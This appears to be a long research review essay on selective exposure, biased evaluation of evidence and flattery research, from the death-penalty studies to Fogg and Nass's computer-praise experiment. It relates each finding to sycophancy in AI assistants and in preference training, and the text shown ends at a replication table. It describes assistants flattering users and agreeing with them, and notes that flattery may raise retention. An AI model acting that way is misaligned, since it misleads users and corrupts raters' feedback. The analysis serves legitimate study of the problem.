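Freedman and Sears (1965) doubted that people avoid information that challenges their views. They reviewed 14 research reports and found that laboratory experiments contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. They thought people mostly receive agreeable information because it surrounds them, which they called "de facto" selective exposure. Someone whose friends all run subscription businesses will hear that such businesses are booming, even if he never avoids contrary information. Cotton (1985) and Frey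 (1986) later reviewed more research and concluded that people do prefer supporting information under many of the conditions Festinger had described.

The reviewers' conclusions match the results of their own experiments. Hart and colleagues list the result for every group, and the 22 groups in experiments by Freedman, Sears or both have an average d of −.19, a slight preference for opposing information. The 56 groups in experiments by Frey, alone or with co-authors, up to 1986 average .39. These averages are rough because they count every group equally and include conditions designed to raise or lower the preference for supporting information.

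The meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues shows that people tend to prefer supporting information when opposing information is also available. But it included only studies that gave people a choice, so it can't show how often both are available in daily life. Freedman and Sears could still be right that most one-sided exposure comes from people's surroundings, even though the University of Illinois said in a press release that the meta-analysis "puts to rest" the dispute.

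Both accounts apply to AI assistants. A rater who compares an agreeable answer with a candid one chooses between them, like a participant in these experiments. A user whose assistant always agrees is in the situation Freedman and Sears described, because they never see the opposing view and so don't need to avoid it.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Hart and colleagues left out research on how people judge information after they have read it. The best-known experiment on this is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They chose 48 students with firm views on the death penalty, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

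One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results. Students also read criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms, then rated both studies on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
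|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done and more convincing. Opponents were unimpressed by both studies, but much harsher on the one that contradicted them.

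Lord and colleagues also reported that the mixed evidence drove the two groups further apart. By the end, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said they were more against it. This result, called attitude polarization, made the experiment famous, but it has held up much less well than the finding of biased ratings.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people recruited online. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than that of the opposing study, compared with 3.1 points in 1979. For opponents, the gap was 2.8 points, up from 1.8. Participants again said their views had hardened.

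But Guess and Coppock think the original design could not show that the evidence caused any hardening of views. Everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group. The students also had to estimate how much their own views had changed, which people may not know. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies that found clearly biased judgments of essays and some polarization in the changes people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarization on average. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concludes that polarization happens, but infrequently.

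The 118 people in the replication were one group in a larger experiment on the death penalty. Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, and in all three they randomly assigned the information people received. If people's views changed at all, they generally moved towards the information, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs. For example, people with extreme starting views on the minimum wage shifted their preferred wage by about a dollar in the direction of the arguments they were given. These are averages, so a few people may still have hardened their views.

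Hostile wording may affect whether opposing arguments polarize people. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against the positions each participant cared about most. They reported polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

People can therefore give a piece of evidence a low rating and still learn from it. The user with the houseplant plan might call the candid answer unconvincing, yet lower their estimate of how many offices will sign up, from a third to a fifth. Preference data would record only that they disliked the answer, so training could discourage answers that helped the user.

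### Looking for faults

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept evidence that fits their beliefs at face value and scrutinize evidence that doesn't. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this by timing how long people spent on each argument.

Their 54 students had stated their opinions on various issues several weeks earlier. They now read one short argument for and one against each of seven proposals. For example, one argument said the death penalty should be abolished because courts might condemn innocent people. The students had to judge only whether each conclusion followed from the reason given, and the instructions stressed that this was different from agreeing with it.

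On five of the seven issues, students with strong opinions rated opposing arguments about half as strong as arguments that supported their view, and spent longer reading them. When the students later listed their thoughts about some of the conclusions on these issues, those who disagreed with a conclusion listed more refutations than those who agreed with it. There was no clear difference on the other two issues, the death sentence for minors and blood alcohol checks on drivers.

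Edwards and Smith attribute this to how people search their memories. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. People then deliberately search for something to use against the argument if it conflicts with those beliefs, but not if it fits them. Whatever they find lowers their opinion of the argument.

Another possible explanation is that people on each side know different facts. They would then mostly recall facts that favoured their side, but they would have no reason to read opposing arguments for longer or list more thoughts about them. The reading times are therefore good evidence for an extra search, but they don't show what people were searching for, since an unexpected argument may just take longer to understand. The listed refutations suggest that people were looking for faults, although students wrote them after they had finished rating the arguments.

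People also scrutinize medical news unevenly, as Ditto and Lopez (1992) tested in an experiment. The psychologist Dan Gilbert described it in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green.

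The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. An unchanged strip was good news for participants who had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and bad news for those who had heard that green meant they did not. Those who got bad news waited much longer before accepting the result and doubted the test more.

Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unfavorable information about him. People could stop once they had decided, and those who disliked the student stopped after fewer cards than those who liked him.

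Extra scrutiny can improve people's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated reasoning and the Wason selection task*, used a puzzle that most people get wrong. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people turn over the A and the 4, but the 4 cannot break the rule. The correct cards are the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Participants who had to test a rule that implied their own early death solved the puzzle more often than those whose rule was not threatening. People could evidently look for counterexamples, but most did so only when they wanted the rule to be false.

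### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

Scrutinizing unwelcome claims more closely can be sensible, because they are often also unlikely. Suppose you are 90% sure that offices in your town want plants, and you commission a survey that gets such questions right 80% of the time. If the survey agrees with you, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is wrong at about 3%. If it disagrees, the chance is about 69%. If you have time to check only one of two such surveys, it makes sense to check the one that disagrees with you. The same reasoning leads people to trust a source more when it agrees with them.

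Prior beliefs could explain much of what Lord and colleagues found. A student who had good reasons to think that the death penalty deters murder had some reason to doubt a study that found otherwise. The enzyme test has a similar problem. Most healthy people expect good news, so a bad result was probably more surprising as well as less welcome.

Even among scientists, caution is hard to distinguish from bias. Taber and Lodge (2006) observe that researchers usually accept results that confirm their hypothesis but look for flaws in the study when the results contradict it. They call it debatable whether this habit is rational, and point out that it lets bad theories persist for too long.

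Researchers can tell bias from sound inference by changing what people want while keeping what they expect the same. They could repeat the enzyme test after telling everyone that half of people have the deficiency. If people still waited longer for the bad result to change, surprise would be a poor explanation. The card experiment comes fairly close to this design because liking someone is weak evidence that he is intelligent. People who liked the student still looked at more cards.

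Another approach is to use tasks that have a correct answer. In the card puzzle, the right cards to turn are the same whether or not you want the rule to be true. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and colleagues, 2022) used games in which one player gives another information but may leave things out. The receiver should be sceptical, just as a flat-hunter should suspect that "less than an hour from the centre" means fifty-five minutes. Receivers were less sceptical when scepticism would lead to an unflattering conclusion about themselves than when the subject was neutral. Prior beliefs cannot easily justify this difference, because the researchers knew how sceptical receivers should have been.

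Edwards and Smith report that the bias in judging arguments depended partly on how strongly people felt about an issue. Sound inference should depend on how sure people are and what they know, not on their feelings. But students who felt strongly about an issue also tended to say they knew more about it, so knowledge may account for some of the effect.

Dismissing a contrary study can be reasonable. Polarization, in which people become surer of their view because of contrary evidence, may be a clearer sign of bias, but it has exceptions. Guess and Coppock note that people who reason by Bayes' rule can move apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about what it implies. In their experiments, people generally moved towards the evidence instead of polarizing.

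The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Prior beliefs justify some of the extra scrutiny in the death penalty experiment, but the experiments with the likeable student and the unflattering conclusion are hard to explain unless people's wishes also affect how much they check.

### Errors that raters miss

The prediction for AI assistants does not depend on which explanation is right: **raters will check an answer that contradicts them harder than one that agrees, so errors in agreeable answers will survive rating more often.**

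Suppose that 4% of offices would rent plants, and the person with the houseplant plan sees two wrong answers. One calls their estimate of a third realistic, and the other says 0.2%. The second answer annoys them, so they look for evidence against it and learn that a rival firm already supplies 3% of offices in a similar town. They mark that answer down as wrong. The same fact casts even more doubt on their own estimate, but they were not looking for evidence against that.

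The harm from uneven scrutiny depends on how often raters are right to begin with. Suppose raters catch 60% of the errors in answers that contradict them, but only 20% of the errors in answers that agree with them. The table shows what would happen to 100 answers of each kind, using invented error rates.

| | Wrong answers | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a well-informed rater | 30 | 18 | 12 |
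| Agrees with a well-informed rater | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Agrees with a misinformed rater | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A well-informed rater who checks agreeable answers less carefully will miss few errors, because few of those answers are wrong. A misinformed rater who does the same misses 40 out of 50 errors, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to give the mistakes high scores.

Closer checking might even help a candid answer if it is correct. Edwards and Smith's students could only search their memories, where they mostly found objections. But a rater who looks up the disputed claim may find that the assistant was right. This is more likely if the rater has time to check and a reason to care about accuracy.

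Paid raters have to read both answers, just as the students in Edwards and Smith's study had to read every argument. Ordinary users can skim or ignore a candid answer, and research on selective exposure suggests that many would.

Researchers could test the prediction by planting factual errors in answers to questions on which raters disagree. Each answer would agree with some raters and contradict others, so the errors would be equally hard to find for both groups. They could record how long raters spent on each answer, what they looked up and which errors they caught. They could also ask raters beforehand how sure they were of their view and how much they wanted it to be true. If raters who were equally sure checked less when they wanted the answer to be right, prior beliefs alone could not explain the difference.

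## Flattery that the recipient sees through: the department store experiments

People tend not to check pleasant claims closely, but most of us do question a salesperson's compliments, because we can see they are meant to sell us something. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, concluded that flattery still influences people who see through it, at least in their reactions before they stop to think.

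### Quick and considered reactions

Chan and Sengupta assume that people can hold two attitudes toward the same thing. An explicit attitude is a conscious judgment that a person can revise. An implicit attitude is an automatic reaction, something like a gut feeling, that the person may not be aware of.

If a shop praises your taste in clothes, you may feel pleased and like the shop a little more. Then you remember that it wants your money, and you think less of it. According to the theory of dual attitudes, the first reaction persists alongside this second judgment and can still influence what you do later.

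Participants read a leaflet that described an invented department store and praised readers for their sense of style and eye for fashion. They overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. They also had little reason to take it personally, since everyone who picked up the leaflet would read the same compliment.

Participants then rated the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds to answer each question, which Chan and Sengupta considered too short to correct a first reaction. Others had no time limit. The researchers used the hurried answers to measure implicit attitudes and the unhurried ones to measure explicit attitudes. The hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably, according to HKUST's summary of the research.

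One of the studies had 55 students. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes how Chan and Sengupta recorded the students' instant and considered responses, then asked again three days later what they thought of the store and whether they would shop there. The students still rated the store more highly after the delay, according to Medical Economics' *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (2010). Implicit attitudes were also better than explicit ones at predicting how likely people said they were to buy something or join the store's club.

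People in a hurry also found praise more attractive in the experiments that Swann and his colleagues published in 1990. In Swann's account, thinking weakens the effect of praise because people compare it with their view of themselves, whereas in the leaflet experiments the reason is that people consider why the store is praising them.

### Choosing a coupon three days later

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose right after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

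This is a large difference. The odds of choosing the flattering store rose from about 1.2:1 to 4:1, equivalent to a d of about 0.7. That is about twice the average preference for agreeable information that Hart and colleagues found.

People who had just seen through the flattery did not punish the store for it. Of these people, 54% chose its coupon, about the share expected by chance.

Chan and Sengupta explain the rise by arguing that after three days, people can no longer easily recall their considered judgment of the store, so their implicit attitude has more influence on their choice. But people may have only one attitude and forget why they had marked the store down. This would be an example of the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reasons for discounting it. The flattering leaflet may also have been easier to remember because it was odder.

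All these explanations except the last imply that reminding people of the store's motive just before they choose would bring the figure back down towards 54%. This is worth testing, because a warning that people read once, days earlier, may have little effect.

### Criticism of the store, and self-affirmation

A third experiment tested whether the good impression would survive bad news. Participants read that the store had drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. This lowered their considered ratings but not their hurried ones, and Chan and Sengupta concluded that implicit attitudes resist attack. However, participants with five seconds to answer may not have had time to recall the drawbacks, so the result may only show again that hurried people leave relevant information out of their judgments.

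The same experiment tested a way to protect people from flattery. Before seeing the leaflet, some participants did a self-affirmation exercise in which they wrote about one of their positive traits. Their hurried ratings of the store were lower than those of the other participants. Scientific American also reports that flattery raised participants' implicit attitudes more when they had first written about an aspect of their personality they would like to change.

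Chan and Sengupta take this as evidence that flattery works through self-enhancement. Praise matters less to people who already feel good about themselves and more to people who have just been thinking about a fault. Neither forgetting nor haste would explain why writing a few lines about themselves changed people's opinion of a shop.

HKUST makes the stronger claim that flattery did not affect the self-affirmed participants at all. Their lower rating does not show this unless it also matches the rating from people who read a leaflet without flattery.

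The effect of self-criticism does not necessarily contradict Swann's finding that people who think poorly of themselves tend to disbelieve praise. Chan and Sengupta's participants had thought about one fault for a few minutes, which is different from having a firm, long-standing low opinion of oneself. The leaflet also praised their dress sense, which they may never have doubted.

### Weaknesses of the experiments

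The coupon experiment is the most convincing because it measured a choice and compared the flattering store with another. The evidence for two separate attitudes is weaker.

The main problem is the use of a five-second limit on questionnaire answers to measure implicit attitudes. If an implicit attitude is outside awareness, people should not be able to report it, however fast they answer. Psychologists more often measure implicit attitudes with reaction-time tasks that don't ask for an opinion. An answer given in five seconds is better described as unconsidered, which does not imply that the attitude is hidden or that the person would still hold it after thinking again.

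In the experiment with the time limit, one group gave hurried ratings and another gave considered ones, so comparing the groups cannot show that one person holds both attitudes. Hurried people might also rate any leaflet more favorably, whether or not it flatters them.

The samples may also be too small to estimate the effects precisely. If 55 students were split about equally into two groups, a correlation of .60 between hurried ratings and later intentions to buy, compared with .20 for considered ratings, could still be due to chance. In the coupon experiment, the gap between 54% and 80% becomes statistically significant with about 25 people in each group, but at that size the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 50 percentage points.

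No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication, but the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* uses the experiments to advise managers to flatter even customers they hardly know. The advice omits the finding that people who had time to think rated the store less favourably than those who did not.

### Ingratiation across 69 studies

Research on ingratiation extends well beyond these experiments and mostly concerns praise from people instead of leaflets. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled this research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of a person's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much others liked them.

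*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post for people who want to earn more so they can give more to charity, gives the averages for each tactic, based on 69 studies. The last column of the table, calculated from d, is the share of people who would rate an ingratiator above the average rating of a non-ingratiator. If a tactic had no effect, the share would be 50%.

| Tactic | d | Share |
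|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 | 62% |
| Agreeing with the person's opinions | 0.23 | 59% |
| Presenting oneself well | 0.15 | 56% |
| A mixture of tactics | 0.10 | 54% |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 52% |

Flattery and agreement, the two main forms of sycophancy in AI assistants, were the most effective of these tactics, though neither had a large effect. The figure for self-presentation combines behaviours with very different effects. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for a poor performance 0.59, while self-promotion slightly backfired (−0.17).

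Flattery was the most effective tactic whether people were trying to please a superior, an equal or a subordinate. Its advantage over other tactics was largest with superiors. Between equals, agreement worked almost as well.

Gordon also found that ingratiation worked less well when it was obvious, but generally still worked a little. This finding fits Chan and Sengupta's conclusion and does not rely on a five-second limit.

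The average effect was positive in laboratories but negative in real workplaces. According to a comment on the forum post, the setting no longer made a significant difference in Gordon's analysis once he allowed for transparency. Perhaps people can tell when a colleague they know well is flattering them, and then think less of that colleague.

But a negative correlation in a workplace can also arise because employees who are doing badly flatter more. A later meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues (2003) found a positive correlation between ingratiation and work outcomes, weaker in the field (r = .21) than in the laboratory (r = .33). Flattery at work probably helps the flatterer on average, but less than short experiments with strangers suggest.

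### Why recipients believe what observers doubt

Gordon also compared the judgments of people who had received the praise with those of people who had only witnessed it. The psychologist Roos Vonk, who has studied this difference most closely, explains in her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that researchers can have one participant receive a flatterer's attention while another watches. Both see the same behaviour, so any difference in their opinions of the flatterer must come from their roles.

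Observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, especially when a subordinate praises a superior, because the subordinate obviously has something to gain. Recipients are less suspicious and like the flatterer more than observers do. Vonk attributes this to self-enhancement, because recipients enjoy thinking the praise is true and so have little reason to examine it. The flatterer may not examine the praise either. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book founded this field of research, described the two as partners in a kind of conspiracy in which both get what they want and neither looks closely at the flattery.

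Recipients might believe a flatterer even if they have no wish to be flattered, because a compliment usually fits what they already believe about themselves. In Markant's model, that fit is a good reason to trust the source. An observer who knows nothing about the recipient's talents has no such reason.

An experiment could separate these explanations by praising people for something they are sure they do badly. If they still trusted the flatterer more than observers did, prior belief could not be the reason. The self-affirmation result from the department store experiments already favours Vonk's view. Writing about one's good qualities should, if anything, make a compliment seem more plausible, but it made the compliment less effective.

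Observers also judge the recipient. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on leaders who grant favours to people who flatter them. Observers often concluded that such a leader was naive and had "fallen for flattery", and they thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. They assumed that anyone who saw through the flattery, as they did, would refuse the favour.

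The leaflet experiments suggest that people can recognise a compliment as a sales pitch and still choose the shop that gave it.

### Interviewers and bystanders

Job interviews offer a practical comparison between recipients and observers, because either the interviewer or a third person may rate the candidate. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled 18 articles on the tactics people use to make a good impression. The table gives the correlation between candidates' use of these tactics and their interview ratings, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

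| Tactics | Interviewer rates | Observer rates |
|---|---|---|
| All tactics | .27 (.19 to .35) | .11 (−.06 to .29) |
| Pleasing the interviewer, e.g. by flattery or agreement | .21 (.09 to .33) | .09 (.04 to .13) |
| Promoting oneself | .30 (.21 to .40) | .13 (−.19 to .46) |

The tactics were more strongly related to ratings by interviewers than to ratings by observers, as Vonk's research would suggest. But the evidence for a difference is thin. Neither the gap for all tactics nor the gap for pleasing the interviewer is statistically significant (p is about .10 and .07, estimated from the intervals). The comparisons are also between different studies, and candidates in the studies with observers used fewer tactics.

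The last row shows that the gap between interviewers and observers is at least as large for self-promotion as for attempts to please. The interviewers' vanity can't explain this, because a candidate who boasts is not flattering the interviewer.

Peck and Levashina propose that interviewers are less able to separate charm from competence because they have to ask questions, listen to the answers and judge the candidate all at once, while observers only have to watch and rate. If so, the interviewers resemble the hurried readers of the leaflet, who had no time to correct their first impressions. Peck and Levashina suggest that employers who regard such tactics as a source of error could have one person ask the questions and another do the rating.

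### Envy of someone else's compliment

Hearing someone else praised can be unpleasant, so an observer may not be a neutral judge of flattery. Chan and Sengupta (2013) tested this in four experiments in *Observing flattery*. Participants witnessed a salesperson in a clothes shop complimenting another customer on her dress sense. To make the compliment seem sincere, Chan and Sengupta could have the salesperson give it after the customer had bought something, when there was no longer a sale to win.

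Earlier research suggested that observers do not mind a compliment they believe is genuine. Chan and Sengupta agreed that observers' considered attitudes may be positive, but found that observers' hurried reactions were negative. In the first experiment, these reactions were more negative when the customer resembled the participant. This supports envy as the explanation, because people feel more envy towards someone like themselves.

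According to HKUST (2016), praise that seemed sincere produced benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves, while praise that seemed insincere produced malicious envy, which makes them want to harm the person they envy. Both kinds of envy left participants frustrated, and in their hurried ratings they disliked the salesperson and even the customer, who had only received the compliment.

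The shop could still profit. In the last experiment, participants who had witnessed the flattery were more willing to buy stylish, expensive jeans instead of a cheaper, less stylish pair, particularly after a delay. The purchase presumably helped them feel as fashionable as the other customer.

Together, the two sets of experiments by Chan and Sengupta suggest that time to think has opposite effects on recipients and observers.

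| | Hurried rating | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of obvious flattery | Favourable | Less favourable |
| Observer of apparently sincere praise | Unfavourable | More favourable |

The comparison is rough because the recipients read a leaflet and the observers witnessed a conversation. Both sets of experiments also measured implicit attitudes with a time limit, so they share that method's weaknesses. If the pattern is right, though, recipients and observers should disagree most about a flatterer when they answer quickly.

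Observers do not always react badly. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. In two versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of "this department", which was either the participants' own department or the philosophy department, where none of them studied. Participants rated him highest when he praised their own department and lowest when he praised nobody. Ratings from those who read his praise of the philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from either other group's.

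A second experiment with 175 students used more distant groups, with the candidate addressing either university students or farmers. Flattery improved the students' ratings of him whether he praised them or the farmers. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that a person who speaks well of others comes across as kind.

This is an exception to the gap between recipients and observers, though perhaps a limited one. The praise was a single mild sentence about a group, and in the first experiment it aroused little suspicion. The students also had time to think about their ratings, and Chan and Sengupta expect observers' considered ratings to be favorable when praise seems sincere.

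### Users who know, and raters who only watch

For AI assistants, the department store experiments suggest that **knowing an assistant flatters will weaken the effect of its praise without fully cancelling it.**

The person with the houseplant plan may well have read that chatbots flatter people. When the assistant tells them they have a real instinct for business, they roll their eyes, and they would mark the answer down in a careful review. But pressing thumbs-up takes only a second, and they may do it without that much thought. Next week, when they have another plan and two assistants to choose from, they may open the one that made them feel capable, having forgotten that they didn't believe the compliment.

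A company's ratings and its user retention figures could therefore conflict. Careful raters might reject flattery that still brings users back, just as the leaflet's readers discounted the compliment but later favoured the coupon.

The leaflet is an imperfect model for an assistant, whose praise could have more or less effect. The leaflet was plainly meant to sell clothes, whereas an assistant usually praises a plan without asking for anything, so users may see less reason to discount the praise. But people read the leaflet once, while someone who is told that every one of their ideas is brilliant may stop enjoying it. Praise might also have less effect when it comes from a machine, a possibility that Fogg and Nass tested with a computer in the 1990s.

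Researchers could test the prediction by warning half of a group of users about flattery, then giving everyone one session with a flattering assistant and one with a plain assistant. Three days later, users would choose which to use again. Some of the warned users would see the warning again just before choosing. If only the second warning helped, a notice at sign-up would offer little protection.

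The research on recipients and observers also predicts that people rating responses to their own writing will reward flattery more than outside raters will. AI researchers have already raised this as a possible problem in collecting preference data.

As a rough estimate, suppose flattery from an assistant shifts author-raters by Gordon's average, a d of 0.31, and has no effect on outside raters. If two answers were otherwise equally good, author-raters would prefer the flattering one about 59% of the time, and outside raters 50%. A reward model fitted to the author-raters' choices would score the flattering answer about 0.35 points higher.

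The true figure could easily be lower. Ingratiation affects liking more than it affects ratings of performance, and a rater choosing the better answer is judging performance. Seeing a flattering answer beside a candid one may also make the flattery more obvious.

Outside raters are biased too. A rater who wants to start a business might envy the praise for the houseplant plan and mark the answer down, even if the plan deserved the praise. Another might reward the assistant for seeming kind, as the Italian students rewarded the candidate who praised farmers.

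To test this prediction, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to several outside raters. Some pairs should include praise for someone else, such as the nursery that will supply the houseplants. If prompt writers favoured that praise as much as praise of themselves, they would just like a warm tone. For the prediction to hold, they must favour flattery more than outside raters do mainly when they are the ones being flattered.

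## Praise from a computer: the experiment of Fogg and Nass

Readers of the department store's leaflet knew why it flattered them, but the compliment might still have contained some information, since a stylish shop may well attract stylish customers. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University tested praise that contained none. They warned students that a computer's praise would have no connection with their work, then had the computer praise it.

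### The animal game

Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, describes the procedure. Forty-one students each played twelve rounds of a guessing game. In every round, the student thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed, usually wrongly. After a wrong guess, the student typed in a question that would help the computer recognise that animal next time.

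One group then moved on to the next round. The other two groups first read praise for the question they had suggested. Fogg and Nass had told one of these groups several times that the computer based its feedback on a comparison with hundreds of other players. They had told the other group that the feedback was random. They called the first kind of feedback "sincere praise" and the second "flattery", although the two groups differed only in what Fogg and Nass had told them.

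Afterwards the students rated their experience on ten-point scales. Those who had heard that the praise was random were in a better mood and felt more powerful than students who got plain feedback. They also enjoyed the game more, thought they had performed better, were more willing to continue, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Students who believed they had earned the praise responded similarly.

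Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that students thought the computer that flattered them at random was as smart as the supposedly accurate one, even though they knew the flattering computer could not evaluate anything. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, users angrily denied that the praise had affected them.

### Why random praise is a sharp test

Praise can please people because it is evidence that they did well, and also because it is nice to hear, whether or not it is evidence. When a teacher calls an essay excellent, the praise usually pleases the student for both reasons.

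Random praise is no evidence of good performance, because the computer gives it to bad questions as often as to good ones. In Trope's terms, it has no diagnosticity. Students who believed the warning still thought better of their performance, though the praise gave them no reason to.

Fogg and Nass found a difference between random praise and plain feedback, which suggests that praise has an effect even with no evidence behind it. Believing that the praise was deserved had no detectable added effect, since they found no difference between "earned" praise and random praise.

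A similar experiment with criticism, which Chiasson summarises, makes it less likely that the students had forgotten the warning, though they may never have believed it. People who had been told that the computer's criticism was random dismissed it, while those who thought they deserved it felt worse about themselves and the computer. People could evidently use the warning when the feedback was unwelcome, much as they look harder for faults in arguments they dislike.

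The plain feedback is a bigger problem. It was only a prompt to begin the next round, so the praised groups got a more responsive program as well as praise. A neutral remark such as "I've added your question" might have produced some of the same goodwill.

The experiment also had only about 14 students in each group. If praise from a computer had the average effect that Gordon found for flattery between people (d = 0.31), a comparison of two groups this small would detect it only about one time in eight. Either the computer's praise had a much larger effect than that, or the experiment probably overestimated the effect. The experiment is even weaker evidence that earned and random praise have similar effects. Even if both groups had given identical average ratings, the true gap between them could have been as large as three quarters of a standard deviation.

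### Social habits and machines

Fogg and Nass's experiment belongs to a larger research programme. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) draw on thirty-five studies to argue that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places. Researchers call the claim about computers CASA, short for "computers are social actors".

The method, as Johnson and Gardner (2005) explain in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, is to take a finding about how people treat one another, replace one of the people with a computer and see whether the finding still holds. In the studies Chiasson summarises, students who wore a blue wristband and worked on a team with a "Blue Computer" thought it more intelligent than students who worked alone with a green computer thought theirs. Students also rated a computer with a female voice as a better teacher about love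 and relationships, and a worse one about computers. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass report an effect on what people did as well as what they said. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

Reeves and Nass argue that people evolved quick social reactions because, for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person. In their view, a computer can also set off these reactions, without people mistaking it for a human. People can suppress the reactions if they stop to think, but not all the time.

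This differs from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a machine has human qualities. If flattery worked because of that belief, it should work better when the machine seems more human. *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010) tested this with a trivia game in which the computer used either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one. People rated the computer with the human voice more highly and followed more of its suggestions, but the human voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery.

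Reeves and Nass tested whether people were responding to the programmer by asking some participants to think about the programmer while they used a tutoring program. Those participants found the computer less friendly and less effective than did participants who heard only about "the computer", so people do not normally seem to think of a person when they use a computer.

It is harder to show that computers and people have the *same* effect. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) point out that many of these studies had no human comparison group, and that studies with one tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers. Fogg and Nass also had no human flatterer, and instead compared their results with earlier psychological research on flattery between people.

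The flattery result may not need a social explanation. A kind sentence in a fortune cookie can cheer people up even though they don't treat the cookie as a person. Researchers could test this by having students draw compliments from a hat after each round. If these improved the students' mood and their opinion of their own questions as much as the computer's praise did, the computer's social role wouldn't be needed to explain those effects, though it might still explain why people thought better of the computer.

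### Taking praise at face value

Praise from another person sometimes backfires. If a teacher congratulates you warmly for adding 3 and 4, you may conclude that she thinks you are not very bright. You may also take her annoyance at a failure as a sign that she expected more of you. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 1986. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated their experiment with computers in place of the human evaluators.

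People responded to the computer's praise and blame, but they took it at "face value". They had worked out what human evaluators must think of them, but seemed unwilling to do the same with the computer.

The result supports CASA only in part, because praise from a machine affects people, but they don't apply all the reasoning that they would apply to a person. This could make flattery from a computer more effective than flattery from a person in some situations. A user who doesn't wonder what an assistant thinks of them won't feel patronised when it calls a trivial question "excellent". Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, applies the 2006 paper to chatbots and warns that their praise will be hard to resist. But chatbots converse far more like people than the software of 2006 did, so users might wonder what a chatbot thinks of them.

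### Repeating the flattery experiment

The closest replication is the second experiment in Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. Japanese students played twelve rounds of the animal game with what they believed was an artificial intelligence in training. They had been told that its feedback was random. One group received mostly praise, one mostly criticism and one no messages. Miura and Nittono excluded ten of the 60 students for extreme answers and analysed the other 50.

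The table sets their averages beside the direction of the original results. Only the difference in calmness is statistically significant.

| Measure | Fogg and Nass: random praise against plain feedback | Miura and Nittono: praise / no message |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (3 to 12) | Higher | 6.82 / 5.95 |
| Calmness (3 to 12) | No separate result | 8.59 / 7.25 |
| Feeling capable, important and dominant (1 to 10) | Higher | 3.47 / 4.07 |
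| Own performance (1 to 10) | Higher | 4.51 / 4.19 |
| Enjoyment of the task (1 to 10) | Higher | 5.55 / 5.90 |
| Wish to continue (1 to 10) | Higher | 4.29 / 4.20 |
| Friendliness of the computer (1 to 7) | Higher regard overall | 4.61 / 4.58 |
| Performance of the computer (1 to 10) | Higher regard overall | 3.43 / 4.31 |

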